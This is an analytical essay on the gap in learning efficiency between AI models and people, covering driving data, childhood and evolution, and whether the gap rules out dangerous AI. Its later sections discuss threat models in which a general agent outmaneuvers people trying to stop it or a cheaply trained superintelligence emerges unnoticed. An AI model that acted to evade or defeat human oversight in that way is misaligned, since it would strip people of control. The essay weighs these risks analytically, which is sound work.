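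*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the argument to driving. Self-driving systems train on enormous amounts of data, while a teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, after nearly two decades of learning how objects move, how people behave and what signs mean. The essay describes the lessons as fine-tuning after a very long pretraining run.

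Patel anticipated this reply. He says that even if all 16 years of a teenager's life count, the companies needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. The essay's figures allow a rough check. Sixteen years at 16 waking hours a day come to about 93,000 hours. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles by themselves, which takes 6.7 million hours at an average of 30 miles an hour, or about 70 times the teenager's waking hours. Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its system, or about 3,600 times the teenager's waking hours at the same speed. Patel's range therefore fits Tesla, though the company may not have trained on every mile. The range is too high for Waymo's road driving alone, but Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles.

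Counting childhood therefore reduces the gap by a factor of more than 4,000, but doesn't close it. The essay attributes much of the remaining gap to network size. A larger network generally needs less data to reach the same performance, but a driving network has to fit on the car's computer. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters, while a human brain has roughly 150 trillion synapses. The essay acknowledges that treating a synapse as one parameter is a crude assumption.

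Patel thinks size can't explain the corresponding gap in language models. In the standard formula for their training, one part of the loss depends on the number of parameters and another on the amount of data. When developers balance parameters and data, the two parts are about equal. An infinitely large model would eliminate the first part, so the second could roughly double without making the model worse. Patel calculates that this would reduce the data needed by a factor of only about 10. The formula comes from models trained on far more text than a person gets, so it may not hold at human amounts of data, but it is the best available evidence and it goes against the essay.

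Steven Byrnes, whose views the essay criticizes, agrees in its comments that comparing 30 hours of lessons with all of Waymo's data is unfair. He proposes instead that a general learning algorithm spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then get 30 hours in a real car with minimal instruction. He argues that no known algorithm could then drive as well as a person, because if one could, somebody would have used it, which would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

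The essay's author concedes that some algorithmic ideas are missing but doesn't expect them to be exotic. The author gives a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of an existing algorithm, EfficientZero V2, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. EfficientZero V2 learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan ahead. It beat the human benchmark on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each. The author also thinks the larger network would be too big for a car, which could explain why no company has built it.

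Even if this guess is right, it wouldn't settle whether the machine or the teenager learns more efficiently, because that depends on whether we count the teenager's lifetime experience or only the driving lessons. Two years of continuous driving is about 17,500 hours, which is far less than the teenager's whole life but almost 900 times as much as 20 hours of lessons.

### Counting childhood and evolution

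Estimates of how much data a child receives depend on how sights are converted into tokens. Patel estimates that all the senses together provide tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, well below what a frontier model trains on. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* concludes instead that a 12-year-old has received 15 times as much data as the largest open training sets contain. It estimates that the eyes send the brain about 12 million bits a second, or 2.4 quadrillion bits by the age of 12. The training sets contain about 40 trillion tokens, or 160 trillion bits at 4 bits of information per token.

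At 4 bits per token, the child's visual data would equal 600 trillion tokens, thousands of times Patel's estimate. Much of that data is repetitive, because a room looks nearly the same from one second to the next. Byrnes also points out that a fair count would include the images that models train on. Like Patel, he cites blind people as evidence that visual data isn't central to general intelligence, though it may still help with driving.

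Amodei suggests counting evolution too. A language model starts with random weights, whereas a baby is born with brain regions already connected to the senses and muscles. He places pretraining somewhere between human evolution and the learning a person does in a lifetime, and in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning. On this view, comparing pretraining only with childhood leaves out what evolution contributed to a person's ability to learn.

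Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold anything like a pretrained model. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, but about 3 billion base pairs at 2 bits each come to only 0.75 gigabytes, which strengthens his argument. GPT-3's weights take up about 350 gigabytes at 2 bytes each, and frontier models take up terabytes. He thinks evolution supplied something more like the settings and goals of the learning process, and that the brain still does the equivalent of training its weights after birth. Chollet similarly calls evolution a very low-bandwidth way of passing on information, which can record only features of the world that stay the same for a very long time.

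Amodei's comparison fits the experience that went into the prior, since hundreds of millions of years of animals lived and died to produce it, while Patel is measuring the information that came out. A small amount of information can still be valuable, because a few good assumptions about objects and causes may greatly reduce the data a child needs. (The experiments that used synthetic data to prepare models for text also gave them very little information about language.) But the genome is too small to hold the equivalent of the facts and vocabulary in a language model's weights, which rules out the version of the defence in which babies are born with them. People have to learn those from far less text than a model does.

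### Which accounting fits which question?

Someone deciding whether to build or use a model should spread the cost of pretraining over all the model's uses, including repeated ones. They should measure that cost in money, because a trillion tokens of web text can cost less than a small set of expert answers. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that models could stay 100 times less data-efficient than people indefinitely and still automate many jobs quickly, since running another copy may cost much less than a salary. People would keep an advantage where the full cost of automating the work exceeds the wages, and where the work changes faster than developers can train models for it.

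The number of people who will use a skill matters as much as how fast a model learns it. It is reasonable to pay hundreds of experts to teach a model a skill that millions of customers need, but absurd to do so for the procedures of a single small office. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* predicts that AI will become expert in thousands of parts of the economy by learning from data specific to each. For the rarest of these, having a model learn from a manual in its prompt may be the only affordable option.

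An engineer who already has a pretrained model should ignore the data used to pretrain it, which can't be recovered, and count only the marginal cost of the new task. Transfer formulas help the engineer decide what to buy next. If the transfer gap is small, more general pretraining may be worth the money, and if it is large, the money should go to examples of the task. A developer who hasn't trained the model yet has to include pretraining and estimate how many tasks will share it.

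Comparing how models and people learn, or which learns better, requires counting total experience. The number of customers should be left out because it is not evidence of how a system learned. The count should include a person's childhood and credit the model for knowing more than any one person. Both corrections are hard to make, so the ratio of 150,000 is a poor measure of how much worse the model learns. Marginal cost alone can't answer the question either, because a fast learner may have an excellent method or just a lot of relevant knowledge. Byrnes's imagined driving test is the right kind of experiment because it would give the machine the equivalent of a childhood as well as driving lessons.

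## What follows for the claim that current AI will not become dangerous?

The learning gap can look reassuring. A system that needs enormous amounts of data for every skill seems unlikely to become an agent that pursues goals in unfamiliar circumstances and outmaneuvers people who try to stop it. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Current AI systems learn inefficiently.
2. A dangerous general agent has to learn new things efficiently.
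3. Nothing in the current approach to building AI will supply efficient learning.
4. Therefore, systems built with the current approach will not become dangerous general agents.

If the three premises are true and "efficiently" means the same thing throughout the argument, the conclusion follows. But it doesn't cover AI built in some other way, or systems that aren't general agents, such as a narrow tool used by someone malicious.

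### Efficient at what stage?

Few-shot evidence bears mainly on the premise that current systems learn inefficiently. It also counts somewhat against the premise that the current approach can't produce efficient learners, because ordinary pretraining gave models the ability to learn from a prompt. It can't show what a dangerous agent would need.

The table separates three meanings of "learn inefficiently" and shows what each would require of a dangerous agent.

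| Stage | Do current systems learn inefficiently? | What a dangerous agent would need |
|---|---|---|
| In training | Yes, since frontier models take in at least tens of thousands of times as much text as a person | To have gained its abilities from little data |
| Within a session | Often not, though they are weaker at finding evidence for themselves | To work out an unfamiliar situation from a few observations |
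| Over months of work | Mostly yes, since their weights normally stay fixed | To keep building on its own experience |

If the argument is about training, its claim about dangerous agents is false, because the amount of data used to train a system doesn't limit what it can do afterwards. A chess program that needed millions of practice games still beats a grandmaster who has played a few thousand.

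If the argument is about learning within a session, it is plausible that a dangerous agent would have to learn efficiently, because an agent that meets resistance has to work out what is happening and respond. But it is now doubtful that current systems learn inefficiently in this sense, since most of the strongest models improve faster at unfamiliar text games than the average college student does. A sceptic could still point out that these models are weak at choosing what to try.

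The argument is strongest for work that takes months. In his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel imagines placing a heavily trained model in Texas politics in 1948 and asks whether it could advise Lyndon Johnson on winning his Senate race better than Johnson could manage alone. A campaign takes months, and a model can't rehearse it thousands of times.

But this version also needs the premise that every route to serious danger includes something the agent must learn slowly from scarce experience. If even one route involves only tasks that developers can train in bulk, the argument fails, however badly the model learns everything else. Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in Transformer, makes the related point that language models could have a "transformational impact" even if they never learned continually and stayed at roughly their current level. He was writing about impact in general, but the same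 reasoning applies to harm.

### Does the gap mean that general AI is far off?

Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, holds that general intelligence requires learning quickly from little data, and puts the chance of general AI before the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000.

The main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. It first imitated recorded human games and then, according to Bouchard, played against itself for 60,000 years of game time. Bouchard compares this with a professional who plays 16 hours a day from birth to age 35, a total of 23 years of play. This deliberately and greatly overestimates how much a human practices, yet the person still learns more than 2,500 times faster.

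This ratio concerns training. AlphaStar had learned only StarCraft, so its record is a poor guide to how fast a broadly pretrained model learns something new.

Bouchard's other point about StarCraft is stronger. Some top players suspected that AlphaStar's win rate stopped rising because the small group of players at its level kept meeting it and learned how to beat it. AlphaStar couldn't learn from those games. Bouchard expects an AI like this to have the advantage in a best-of-five match played in one sitting, and a person to have it in a best-of-100 match over a month.

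That is a good reason to doubt that a system with fixed abilities could win a long struggle against people who adapt. But it also means that a poor learner can win a short one. We can't tell from learning speed whether a dangerous situation would resemble the short match or the long one, because that depends on the task.

Bouchard also argues that developers can't make up for slow learning with more data and computing power, because the computing would take too much electricity and the data for many skills doesn't exist. Bouchard cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that scaling up reinforcement learning for language models by as much again would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. As examples of missing data, therapists rarely record their sessions, and there may be few or no videos of someone using an obscure factory machine.

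These are good objections to teaching a model every skill by brute force, but they are weaker if a model can learn the factory machine from its manual and a few attempts. Bouchard replies that even a model that kept learning after release would learn far too slowly, but that claim relies on the ratio from AlphaStar's training. Tests of in-context learning are better evidence on that point, and their results are more mixed.

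Bouchard is also more confident in the forecast than the argument justifies. Bouchard accepts that 1,000 more years of progress would surely produce the missing knowledge, but sees no particular reason to expect it soon. If the discovery were equally likely to come at any time in those 1,000 years, the chance of its coming by the end of 2032 would be about 0.7 percent, seven times Bouchard's upper limit. Turning the discovery into a working system would take extra time, which lowers the figure, but the field is spending far more on the search than an even spread over 1,000 years implies, which raises it.

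### Could a better algorithm be more dangerous?

Steven Byrnes also thinks that language models lack something essential, but he finds this alarming. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that they will never become superintelligent, meaning much better and faster than people at working things out in essentially every field. He expects superintelligence to come instead from a different kind of AI that learns more like the brain does.

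His evidence that such an algorithm exists is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning system that starts out with random connections. Like Patel, he thinks the genome can specify little beyond the learning method. Yet the same basic brain design lets people take up farming, physics or industrial design, or learn to operate a new robot. He argues that language models get most of their power from imitating human text, which quickly gives them useful abilities but leaves no clear way to go far beyond what people already know.

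Byrnes then makes a series of guesses about the new kind of AI:

- Training it from scratch to human level would take about one consumer gaming GPU, the graphics chip in a home computer.
- Because the training would need so little computation and would be easy to run in parallel, it would take perhaps a couple of weeks.
- Once the approach was clearly relevant to general AI, reaching superintelligence would take up to about 30 person-years of further research.
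- In calendar time, that step would take two years at most.

If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could build a superintelligence, and governments would gain little by monitoring every giant data center. Society also wouldn't get years of practice with weaker versions. He calls it baffling over-optimism to put the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent or less.

*AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay on a Wellesley College website, agrees with Byrnes that efficient learners wouldn't need larger data centers, and mentions this as a reason to stop investing heavily in language models. Byrnes concludes instead that the most dangerous research could go on almost unnoticed.

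Byrnes and Bouchard disagree mainly about what might replace current models. Byrnes expects general AI in "probably 5–25 years". If every date in that range is equally likely, counting from his June 2025 post, the chance that general AI arrives before the end of 2032 is about one in eight. That is more than 100 times Bouchard's upper limit.

The brain shows that efficient general learning is possible, but not that researchers will find the method soon or that it will run on one GPU. Byrnes presents his numbers as guesses. He also concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much profit at stake, though he offers wheels on suitcases as an example of a simple idea that came late. He says he believes language models won't reach superintelligence, but he doesn't argue for that view in this post.

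Some of his worry would still apply even if the numbers were far off. If training took 1,000 gaming GPUs instead of one, a modest company could still afford it. But efficient learning alone doesn't make a system hostile, so his conclusion also depends on the system's goals, which he discusses in a companion post.

Even if the sceptical argument is sound, it offers little reassurance, because its conclusion covers only the current approach. To conclude that AI in general won't become dangerous, one also has to believe that no better approach will arrive soon. Bouchard believes this, but Byrnes doesn't, and knowing the size of the learning gap wouldn't show which of them is right.

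### Do models generalize worse than people?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave a similar diagnosis in Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*. He said that models generalize "dramatically worse than people" and called this the most fundamental problem. He described a model that introduces a second bug in a program while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second.

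Sutskever compares models to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorizes every technique and becomes one of the best. Models get even more practice, he says, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more. He and Patel both expect a second student, who practices for 100 hours and also does very well, to have a better career than the first.

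The analogy explains why a model can excel on tests and still disappoint at work, but not what makes the second student better. When Patel asked what that student had been doing before the 100 hours, Sutskever answered only that some people have the "it" factor.

Sutskever argues that evolution may have given people excellent priors for seeing and moving, because our ancestors needed both for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and those are recent. He infers that people may simply have "better machine learning, period". Evolution could still have supplied the learning method itself, but his argument counts against the idea that people learn fast only because they are born knowing a lot about each subject.

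Sutskever doesn't conclude that AI will stay harmless. He thinks people are proof that machines can learn as well as people do, though he allows that neurons may do more computation than researchers assume. He imagines a superintelligence as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can quickly learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Patel added that copies of one model could learn different jobs and pool what they learned, which people can't do. Asked how to make this go well, Sutskever said that "the whole problem is the power". He sees poor generalization as the obstacle between current models and much more powerful ones, and his company is trying to overcome it.

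### The bet on varied training

Some researchers are betting that inefficient training can produce an efficient learner if the training tasks are varied enough. If they are right, the current approach will produce efficient learners. Amodei expects broad reinforcement learning to have this effect on Anthropic's models. DeepMind researchers tried it earlier with an agent called AdA, which they trained on a vast range of tasks so that it could adapt to new ones from a few attempts. Their paper *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) calls adapting within minutes an important milestone on the way to general intelligence. It argues that an agent has to learn quickly from feedback because some tasks are impossible to get right at the first attempt.

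In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) give the most detailed statement of the bet for language models. Their company, Mechanize, builds training environments for reinforcement learning, so they have a financial interest in the bet. They accept that the abilities models gain from reinforcement learning generalize poorly, but blame narrow training. GPT-3's broad pretraining made much task-by-task fine-tuning unnecessary, and they expect reinforcement learning across thousands of varied environments to similarly produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks.

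They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, trained on about 600,000 math problems. At five minutes each, these would take a person about six years of nonstop work. They think matching the computing budgets of pretraining would require tasks that would take a person about 10,000 years, roughly 1,700 times as long. To get enough tasks, they propose having models rebuild existing software from a detailed specification, with a program to check that the copy behaves exactly like the original.

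*OmniRL* (2025) tests a similar idea on a small scale by training agents in large numbers of randomly generated worlds. The agents could then learn some standard test environments they had never seen, including a pendulum task and games with several players. The number of training tasks affected how the agents learned. Agents that mainly identified which familiar task they were facing needed fewer attempts on those tasks but often failed to generalize. This fits the regression experiments, in which small transformers learned new tasks only after training on enough different ones. In both cases, though, the new tasks were still fairly similar to the old ones.

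Patel considers it an open question whether the bet will succeed for language models. He points out that they have been slow to learn to use ordinary websites, although a program can easily check whether an order went through. A thousand copies of a model can't practice on Amazon's real checkout page because Amazon would block them, so developers have to build imitation sites. If training on code and mathematics generalized very widely, models would need less of this practice. He still expects models to master computer use soon, once they can build the imitation sites themselves.

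Barnett and colleagues think training on software could produce systems that complete very complex software projects but still lack people's open-ended abilities, such as high-level management. They don't expect it to automate all work. If they are right, the sceptical argument could hold for running a business but fail for writing software. Anyone using it to rule out danger would have to show that a system with exceptional software skills, but slow learning elsewhere, couldn't do serious harm.
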